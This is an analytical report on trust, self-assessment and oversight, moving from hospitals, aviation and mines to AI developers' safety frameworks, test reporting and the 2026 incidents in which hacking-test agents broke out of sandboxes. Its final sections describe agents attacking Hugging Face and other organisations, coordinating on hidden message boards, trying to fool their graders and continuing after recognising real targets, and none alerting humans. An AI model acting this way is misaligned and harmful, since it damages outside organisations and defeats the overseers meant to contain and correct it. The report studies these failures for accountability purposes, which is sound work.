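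In Australia, homes that rated themselves highly also tended to get high ratings from inspectors, with a correlation of 0.88 between the two ratings. This does not prove that self-assessment can replace inspection. The correlation would have been just as high if every home had claimed to meet three more standards than it really did, and the homes were rating themselves in a system where inspectors also visited.

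### Protection that does not depend on a kind manager

Few organisations can give every employee an understanding manager. American aviation has tried to reduce the fear of reporting through written rules instead. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which takes confidential reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. NASA has no power over pilots' licences, and it removes identifying details before sharing reports, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does have that power, doesn't receive the reporter's name.

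Reporting also protects pilots from some penalties. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will normally waive the penalty if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot has a clean record for the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of qualification or competence. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached.

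Individual airlines run a second kind of scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). Each report goes to a committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union, which reviews it and decides how to respond. The airline and the FAA agree to respond to most honest mistakes with correction instead of punishment. The agreement does not cover intentional disregard for safety, crime, drug or alcohol use, or deliberate falsification.

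Under similar rules, the engineer who chose the wrong time limit could report it safely, but a manager who removed the problem from the weekly summary to protect the release date could not. This distinction is sensible, but it means that such a scheme mostly collects failures people don't mind admitting. Because the reports are voluntary, NASA can't use them to estimate how often anything happens. A regulator that wants to catch developers deliberately skipping their tests still needs inspections.

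### When control backfires

Some economists think that checking people can make them behave worse. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this idea in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, using a laboratory game with two players, a principal and an agent. The agent had 120 points and could give any number of them to the principal, who received double that amount. Before the agent chose, the principal could either set a minimum or leave the amount entirely up to the agent.

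When principals could require a minimum of 10 points, agents gave an average of 17.5 points if the minimum was imposed and 23 if it was not, so imposing it left the principal worse off. When the minimum was 20, imposing it left the principal better off, because agents gave about 25 points with it and 17 without it. Many of those who gave less under control said they saw it as a sign of distrust. These results suggest that weak control can be worse than none, but that strong control can benefit the principal despite the resentment it causes.

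Later experiments found a smaller effect. In a study published in 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the game with the two lower minimums in four student samples, 476 participants in all. They largely confirmed that control makes some people give less, but the loss was usually too small to make control a bad choice for the principal.

The game is also a poor model of retesting a classifier. The principal knew exactly how generous the agent had been, whereas a board doesn't know how good an engineer's safeguard is and can find out by retesting it. A retest also doesn't force the engineer to do anything. It could still offend her, and if she then stopped volunteering problems, the board might lose more information than it gained from the retest. Neither the original experiment nor the repetitions measured that loss, because the agents had nothing to report.

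Evidence from real inspections is messier but more relevant. The head of an American nursing-home trade association told Makkai and Braithwaite that managers who thought a fine unfair would pay it out of the food budget and blame the government. Control can also produce meaningless paperwork. After enforcement action, one nursing home had to set goals for its residents' care and chose easy ones, such as keeping food out of a resident's purse on three days out of seven. An AI developer that must set pass marks for its own tests has the same temptation to make them easy to meet.

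After a mining disaster in New South Wales, the mines inspectorate came under political pressure, stopped relying on advice and persuasion, and became much tougher. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, concluded from their fieldwork that the old approach could lead to the industry capturing the regulator, and that the new one could be equally counterproductive. Mining inspectors and companies deal with each other constantly, and their work depends on trust. Their *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* found that mines belonging to one company applied the same safety systems differently, and that trust between workers and managers helped explain the differences in safety. As in Edmondson's hospitals, the people at each site mattered more than the company's policy.

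Detection still matters. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai studied what nursing-home managers expected to happen if they broke the rules. They found some support for the idea that managers comply more when they think detection is likely, but none for the idea that they comply more when they think punishment is likely or severe. A regulator that wants to avoid resentment could therefore inspect often and punish lightly, at least for honest mistakes.

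### Trust that stops people from looking

Trust may encourage people to speak up, but it can also discourage their colleagues from checking their work. In a 2004 study of 71 self-managing teams of MBA students, the management researcher Claus Langfred found that members of high-trust teams monitored one another less. This did little harm where members worked closely together, because they saw each other's work anyway. Where members also had a lot of individual autonomy, high trust was associated with worse performance, apparently because mistakes and failures of coordination went unnoticed.

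The teams in Langfred's study were students doing coursework, and no one's safety depended on them. But many engineering teams at AI developers probably resemble the ones that did badly. They hire able people, give each a separate part of the system, and expect them to work independently. Two engineers who admire each other may each assume that the other has tested the classifier on a busy server.

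Stacey Conchie and Ian Donald, who studied safety on British offshore oil and gas installations, argued that distrust can be useful when it keeps people alert to what their colleagues are doing. Calum Burns, Kathryn Mearns and Peter McGeorge studied trust at a British gas plant in 2006. Workers said in a questionnaire that they trusted their workmates, supervisors and senior managers. But the researchers found trust only in workmates when they used a priming task, which is meant to reveal automatic attitudes that people don't state. If this is right, workers are least likely to check on their workmates. They may also report faults to them rather than to a supervisor or manager who can act, even though they say in the company's survey that they trust both.

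Formal checks can have the same weakness. In the nursing home that inspectors thought should probably close, a doctor and a pharmacist had signed blank medication sheets. Each signature was supposed to show that a qualified person had looked at the entry, but the two had trusted whoever would write it. Someone reading the finished sheet couldn't have known that it was signed blank.

### Engineers with shares, secrets and launch dates

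No published survey or interview study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure whether engineers at AI developers report more faults when they trust their managers, or check less when they trust their colleagues. Any claim about this has to be based on findings from hospitals, nursing homes, aircraft and mines, and some of those findings apply to AI developers much better than others.

The clearest difference between nurses and engineers who report problems is how much money they could lose. A nurse who reports a wrong dose may face humiliation or discipline, and a good manager can spare her both. An engineer who owns shares in her employer may also lose a lot of money if her report delays a release and a rival gets ahead. Her manager can't compensate her for that, and he probably owns shares too. Trust should therefore encourage reports of small faults more than reports that could stop a release.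 A developer might receive hundreds of reports a month and take them as proof of an open culture, even though nobody has mentioned a problem serious enough to stop a release. It would learn more by counting how many reports led it to delay one. Shares can also encourage honesty, because a disaster could make them worthless, but the disaster may never happen, while the loss from a delay is immediate and fairly certain.

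Secrecy makes the aviation model harder to copy. A pilot can write to NASA because a reporting system exists outside the airline and everyone accepts that she may use it. An engineer who has promised to keep her employer's technical details confidential may not know whether she can describe a fault to anyone outside. Removing her name may not protect her, because perhaps only three people at the developer know about the time limit, whereas thousands of pilots might have misread the same altitude instruction. To use a similar reporting scheme, AI engineers would need explicit permission to disclose technical details, and protection that still works if their employer guesses who wrote the report.

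Legal advice can also make written reports less frank. By 2004, an American nursing home might begin its plan for correcting faults by stating that it did not admit to any of them. Braithwaite and his co-authors quote one such plan from Wisconsin and saw many like it. An AI developer's lawyers could easily encourage similar habits, and engineers might then mention problems only in conversation, where assessors would not find them.

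Competition over launch dates matters most at the second step of the chain, where the manager decides whether to believe the engineer. He can avoid acting on her report just by asking for more evidence than she can collect in nine days, without punishing her or hiding anything. With psychological safety, she will tell him about the fault, but he still has no added reason to act on it. A rule could give him one by holding the release until somebody who does not answer to him has examined the log and either confirmed the fault or ruled it out.

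The nursing-home results transfer least well to AI developers, because two inspectors could walk round a home and judge most of it in a day. If a trusted manager misled them, they had a fair chance of noticing at the next visit. An assessor who trusts an AI developer gets much less of this feedback. The finding about reported errors transfers best, since it requires only that people make mistakes and can choose whether to mention them. Planted faults can test an assessor, but a developer could also use them to measure how often its own engineers speak up, by counting how many of the people who come across a fault tell someone.

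## What developers say about their own safety work

Suppose the engineer's warning about the slow classifier gets past her manager and reaches the executives. People outside the company will still hear about it only if the company tells them, usually in documents it writes about itself. The two most important kinds are safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which model abilities require which safeguards. A system card is a report released with a new model that describes the tests the developer ran and how it judged the results.

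The developer does every part of this safety work itself. Suppose its framework forbids releasing any model that gives intruders "significant help" unless the model has a strong safeguard, and its engineers find that a new model completes 60 of 100 practice break-ins. Somebody at the company then has to decide whether 60 amounts to significant help, whether a classifier that blocks 98 percent of requests is a strong safeguard, and how much of this to report in the system card.

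| Step | What the developer decides | What an outsider has to take on its word |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the framework | Which abilities are dangerous and what safeguards they call for | That the company did not draw the line just above what its next model can do |
| Running the tests | Which tests to use, on which version, and how hard to try | That a low score means a weak model and not a weak effort |
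| Interpreting the results | Whether the model has crossed the line | That the company would have accepted the opposite answer |
| Deciding on release | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | That the executives saw the bad results and gave them more weight than the launch date |
| Publishing the system card | What to include and what to remove | That nothing important is missing |

Anthropic has published comparatively detailed rules on who makes decisions about the safety of its models. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its own experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the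 company, learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models make the world dangerous anyway.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version is so heavily redacted that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is that capable, and its executives, board or trust decide whether the redactions are that heavy. The trust can also ask for a review at any time, and at least 200 employees see the full report and could object to a misleading public version. Another outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

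### Test results that don't settle the question

Interpretation is often the weakest of these steps. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, examined what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published on whether their models could help with biological weapons and hacking. OpenAI's o3 model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI concluded that its models were only on the verge of giving novices meaningful help, and did not explain what score would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without any human scores for comparison. OpenAI's Deep Research system solved 70 percent of a set of professional-level hacking exercises, yet OpenAI held that its models did not do well enough on such exercises to be dangerous. The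 companies' conclusions may all have been right, but readers had no way to check them.

The post also criticised the companies' elicitation, meaning their efforts to get a model's best performance in tests. After Meta reported weak results on some hacking tests, other researchers repeated them with better methods and raised the score on one set of tasks from 5 to 100 percent. The model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests couldn't have shown that. Google DeepMind raised its own score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. The post acknowledged that it deliberately chose examples of bad testing, because companies reveal too little for a systematic study. The examples still show that a developer's test can have a low probability of detecting a dangerous capability.

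Some reports from 2026 are franker about these problems. In February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like, so it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work. Later that month, when it announced a new version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, partly because more powerful models come out before such trials finish. Readers now know why the company is unsure, which partly answers the 2025 complaint, but they still have to trust its judgement about what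 to do.

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released the same month, is less reassuring. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the case using research by the Midas Project, which tracks changes to developers' safety policies. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability as "High". On a plain reading of OpenAI's framework, that rating called for safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims that its makers did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the report's introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability, so on its reading a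 model could avoid the requirement because nobody knew how to measure the ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was perfectly clear, but no independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could help make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards against misuse and theft, and would pause training or delay release until it had them. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the American government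 to act.

Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic kept its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Some stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop state-backed thieves, became recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Under the current version, it still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models able to automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay as needed to contain the risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, all competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe, and Anthropic has to match them before going ahead. In April the company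 clarified that it remained free to pause for other reasons.

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and a cautious company that fell behind could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also wrote that governments had moved slowly and that no single company could meet some of the highest standards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who thought unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, took the change as a sign that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models.

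Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, gave one reason for the change in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company's leaders thought their models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. The old policy seemed to require security against state-backed attackers at that point, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve it in time without something like a pause, perhaps of several years. Everyone who judged whether a model had reached a threshold therefore knew that a "yes" could lead to such a pause. Gallagher quotes him as describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

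A company that has to stop work when it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to find one, much as Edmondson's nurses had reason to hide errors from punitive managers. Karnofsky's argument supports two remedies. Anthropic could make such a finding less disruptive by dropping the pause, as it did, or it could have someone else decide whether the model had reached the danger threshold. Anthropic accepts much of the case for the second. It writes in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers, and that it can't bring this about alone.

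Critics of Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy were angrier about the broken commitments than about the new policy itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that people had relied on the old commitments, and that breaking them would make it harder for anyone to trust Anthropic or for companies and governments to coordinate. He thanked the company for announcing the change openly instead of changing the rules just before a release. He also quoted Oliver Habryka, who said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and didn't want the company to keep it, but he objected that Anthropic had gained a good deal from a promise it could withdraw whenever it liked.

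Anthropic's staff dispute this. Evan Hubinger had earlier rebuked a critic for doubting that the policy set clear conditions for a pause. He replied that he had said only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a binding promise, but wrote in the comments on his post that he had seen surprisingly few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom, and who had made important plans because of it.

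Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop the promise, but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used its exit when the time came, which would have tempted the company to understate how much its own models added to the danger. Williams and Freund think that dropping the promise and explaining why is the most honest option, but they worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without offering the new Risk Reports in return.

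Whether or not the change was honest, it makes Anthropic harder to check. An outsider could in principle have tested the old promise by asking whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the required safeguards existed. The new promises depend on whether Anthropic has "clear evidence" about its rivals' plans and "believes" that it has a significant lead, and outsiders can hardly judge either.

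### Promises and conduct elsewhere

Other developers have kept their frameworks but departed from them in practice, according to Gallagher. In August 2025, xAI published a rule that it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a standard honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for programming. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 percent of the time.

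Google has committed in its framework to run new safety tests whenever an update makes a model materially better. In February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a version of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The update scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new tests, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations covered it. The spokesperson later said that Google had done additional tests and found it safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If she is right, customers used the new model for seven days while Google referred them to tests of its predecessor. Only Google knows which model was running, so she can't prove it.

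The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Most of the evidence came from public documents, and five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

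| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F | F |

Every company did better on what it tells outsiders than on existential safety, which covers its plans for keeping control of much more powerful systems. The institute concluded that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation, and that stated commitments were therefore an unreliable guide to what companies do. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges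 to pause unilaterally.

The grades are less reliable than the finding about weakened pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a policy. The indicators for information sharing include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed, and a gap between C and C+ probably means little.

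Older promises have a mixed record too. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 American AI companies, and Apple became the sixteenth in 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. On the promise to protect model weights, the files that a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the public has no evidence that the company kept its promise. It doesn't prove that the company has poor security, since a careful company might keep its defences secret.

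The same weakness affects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Anthropic and OpenAI had already pledged that month to let assessors work inside their companies. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that it is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". The external auditor is an advance on the promises of 2023, but its value depends on what the auditor may see and publish, and a company that restricts either will face no legal penalty under the accord.

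### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry has a longer history of such promises. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. The American chemical manufacturers' association responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Its members agreed to follow common principles on safety and pollution, but there were no explicit penalties for breaking them.

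In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked by comparing members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies. They found no sign that the programme had sped up improvement, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox took this as evidence that it is hard for an industry to regulate itself without explicit sanctions, because a company can share in the programme's good reputation while leaving the expensive work to others.

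King and Lenox's result doesn't prove that Responsible Care made any company worse. Companies chose whether to join, and those that did may have differed from the rest in ways that slowed their improvement. AI also has only a handful of leading developers, so a broken promise is easier to notice than it would be among hundreds of chemical companies. But King and Lenox could do their study only because American law made factories report their toxic emissions on a common basis. No comparable figures exist for AI safeguards, so a researcher studying whether signatories of the White House Accord improved faster than other developers would have to rely mostly on the companies' own accounts.

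### The case for voluntary rules

Developers still have a good argument for writing their own rules while the science is immature. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026. In April it gave its trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it redefined its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and in April and July it revised its definition of automated AI research, which it admitted had been hard to define. A legislature would have needed years to make the same changes. Gallagher reports that the policy writer Dean Ball makes a similar argument about California's AI safety law. Ball sees the law's leaving the details to companies as a strength, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to set the best standards.

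Speed also makes it easier to weaken a rule. Until July, Anthropic promised to share its unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had ordinary security clearance. Now it promises to share them with at least 200 employees. It cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information, and these reasons may well be sound. But the change reduces the number of people who could notice if the public version were misleading, and Anthropic didn't need anyone outside the company to agree to it.

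Voluntary rules can change behaviour even when nobody enforces them. Karnofsky credits the old policy with much of Anthropic's work on classifiers that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The classifiers needed cooperation from busy people in many departments, and a public commitment gave those people a reason to put the work ahead of other tasks. He is less sure that the effort was worth it, and suspects that the policy's emphasis on protecting model weights drew attention away from more ordinary security. His account is modest evidence because he is an insider describing his own project, but it does include some unflattering findings.

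Companies have published other unfavourable findings about themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Such admissions are evidence of integrity, but a shorter list may mean only that a company admits less, as with nurses' error reports. Anthropic judged that its lapses had posed minimal risk. It responded to the late tests by lengthening the required interval from three months to six, which it said would avoid rushed work, and an outsider has little basis for disagreeing.

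## The 2026 agent incidents: assumptions that were not checked

The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened during safety work. Both companies were measuring how well their models could hack as agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own by running programs. In these tests, a developer switches off the safeguards that customers get, to see what the model can do without them. It relies instead on a sandbox, a test environment that is supposed to be cut off from the internet and any system outside the test.

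The organisations that would suffer if a sandbox failed had no say in how it was built. They depended on OpenAI and Anthropic to contain the agents, and those companies in turn depended on their own engineers and a contractor.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Agents from an OpenAI hacking test got into its production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, according to a timeline on Philipp Dubach's blog. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It also didn't know which model the agent ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*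 (2026).

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI says it had not yet connected the attack with its agents. On 19 July a monitoring tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. A day later, staff found Hugging Face login details in files the agents had stored, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins after the attack and had found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July.

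OpenAI could have caught the problem much earlier. In May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied them all with software. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and agents going online without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. The responders traced it to a hacking test and noticed the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The test continued until the overloaded service broke down on 4 July. Staff then discovered that agents had taken control of the service. They took it offline and closed the gaps they had found. They restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board a day later.

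The advice of 27 June would have been reasonable if the sandbox had been sealed, since agents that exchange messages inside a closed system can't harm anyone outside it. But some agents had already reached the internet in May. OpenAI concedes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. Two groups of their colleagues who could interpret the logs had seen it by then, but the information went no further. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

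### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs examined. The earliest cases dated from April. The tests ran in environments belonging to Irregular, a contractor that builds and helps to run hacking tests. Anthropic thought these environments had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies they did, and neither company realised.

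A misunderstanding like this can last for months because the developer has some reason to think that the specialist it hired has dealt with the matter, while the specialist has some reason to think the same of its client, which knows its own models best. Anthropic lists several steps that could have exposed the error, including testing every route to the internet before the tests began, watching the logs during the tests, and reading more of the records afterwards. The first takes little effort. The last was evidently feasible too, because when Anthropic started reading on 23 July, it found suspicious runs the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next, from evidence that had been in its files since the spring.

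Anthropic also passed the false assurance on to the models, telling Claude in its instructions that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation and published the package. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials, reached several hundred rows of a company's data, and carried on after recognising in its reasoning that the company was real. A newer internal model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases, but they suggest that a developer shouldn't count on a model's judgement to catch a mistake in the developer's own instructions.

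Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. That seems fair for the open connection, but less so for the runs in which Opus 4.7 continued against a target it had identified as real. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the company has revised its count to four incidents, the fourth involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and that all four arose in environments built by the same outside partner.

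Knowing that a connection is open doesn't remove the danger either. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

### One contractor, several developers

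Irregular was also involved in incidents at Meta and Google. Developers have good reasons to share a contractor: few firms can build realistic hacking tests, and a specialist works with more models than any single client does. But when developers share a contractor, one mistake by that contractor can affect several of them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 20 test designs has a connection left open by mistake. If four developers hire four separate contractors, all four will be exposed at once about one time in 160,000. If all four use the same design from one contractor, this will happen one time in 20. The average number of exposed developers is 0.2 in both cases, but with a shared design the failures happen together. Each developer may also be reassured that its rivals use the same environment without complaint, but that is no evidence that the environment is secure if none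 of the rivals has checked it.

Sharing a contractor has one advantage, because a contractor that learns of a fault from one client can look for it everywhere. This depends on the client reporting the fault quickly. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on Thursday 23 July and notified Irregular on Monday 27 July. For those four days, Irregular had no warning from Anthropic to check the environments it ran for other clients.

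Teams within a single company can come to share an assumption in the same way when they rely on sandboxes. OpenAI's agents worked in separate containers, so a team running one test had no obvious reason to worry about another team's agents. But all the agents used the same software service, and their separation was only as reliable as that service. A team could have inspected its own container carefully and found nothing wrong.

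### How long the others waited

People outside the companies waited longest to learn of the 2026 incidents. In one case, an agent gained access on 18 June to a portal for Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme for older people. The government did not learn of this until 10 September.

| First event | Later event | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security tool raises an alarm, 27 June | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems, 11 July | 14 days |
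| Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems, 11 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved, 20 July | 9 days |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack, 16 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible, 21 July | 5 days |
| First break-ins by Claude models, some time in April | Anthropic notifies the organisations, 27 July | 88 to 117 days |
| Anthropic identifies all three incidents, 24 July | Anthropic notifies the organisations, 27 July | 3 days |
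| Agent gains access to the Medicare portal, 18 June | The government learns of it, 10 September | 84 days |

Each delay combines the time a developer takes to notice an incident with the time it then takes to tell the victim. At OpenAI and Anthropic, almost all of the delay was in noticing. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic took three days, two of them a weekend. Requiring developers to notify victims within 72 hours of finding out would therefore have changed these dates very little, but requiring them to read their test records every week might have saved months. The Medicare dates don't show which part caused the delay. If the developer found out only in early September, it had monitored its agents badly, but it would be much worse if it had known since June and kept quiet.

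Victims cannot be relied on to notice a break-in. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team, shut the intruders out within two days. But by the end of July, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations that Claude broke into, and neither had noticed anything.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them otherwise. They have a stake in the argument because they are campaigning for a bill that would license outside verifiers. Their claim is right about Anthropic's cases but too strong for the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face had already gone public, informed the authorities and recorded the address of an OpenAI server, and it might well have worked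 out the rest. Still, Anthropic looked for incidents of its own only because OpenAI had disclosed one. If OpenAI had kept quiet, three other organisations could have waited longer to learn of the thefts.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, to examine what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the result. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises in three visits between late July and mid-August. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model for their analysis.

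On 29 July, Wijk and colleagues agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. These covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, how to correct it, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the review to 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the official period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly everything the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later.

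OpenAI's report mostly follows the intrusion step by step, while the outside investigators focused on why the agents joined in and how they organised themselves. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had a task that an error in the test had made impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI describes agents searching Hugging Face for material and solutions relevant to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that most wanted information about the program that would score them, so that they could fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60 percent had this as their main aim and about 30 percent wanted solutions or other agents' records. An AI model classified the agents' aims, and the investigators didn't have time to check its classifications closely.

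In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this seldom stopped them. In about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote, the investigators found between three and six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and none did. This result is relevant to any developer that hopes its agents will report one another.

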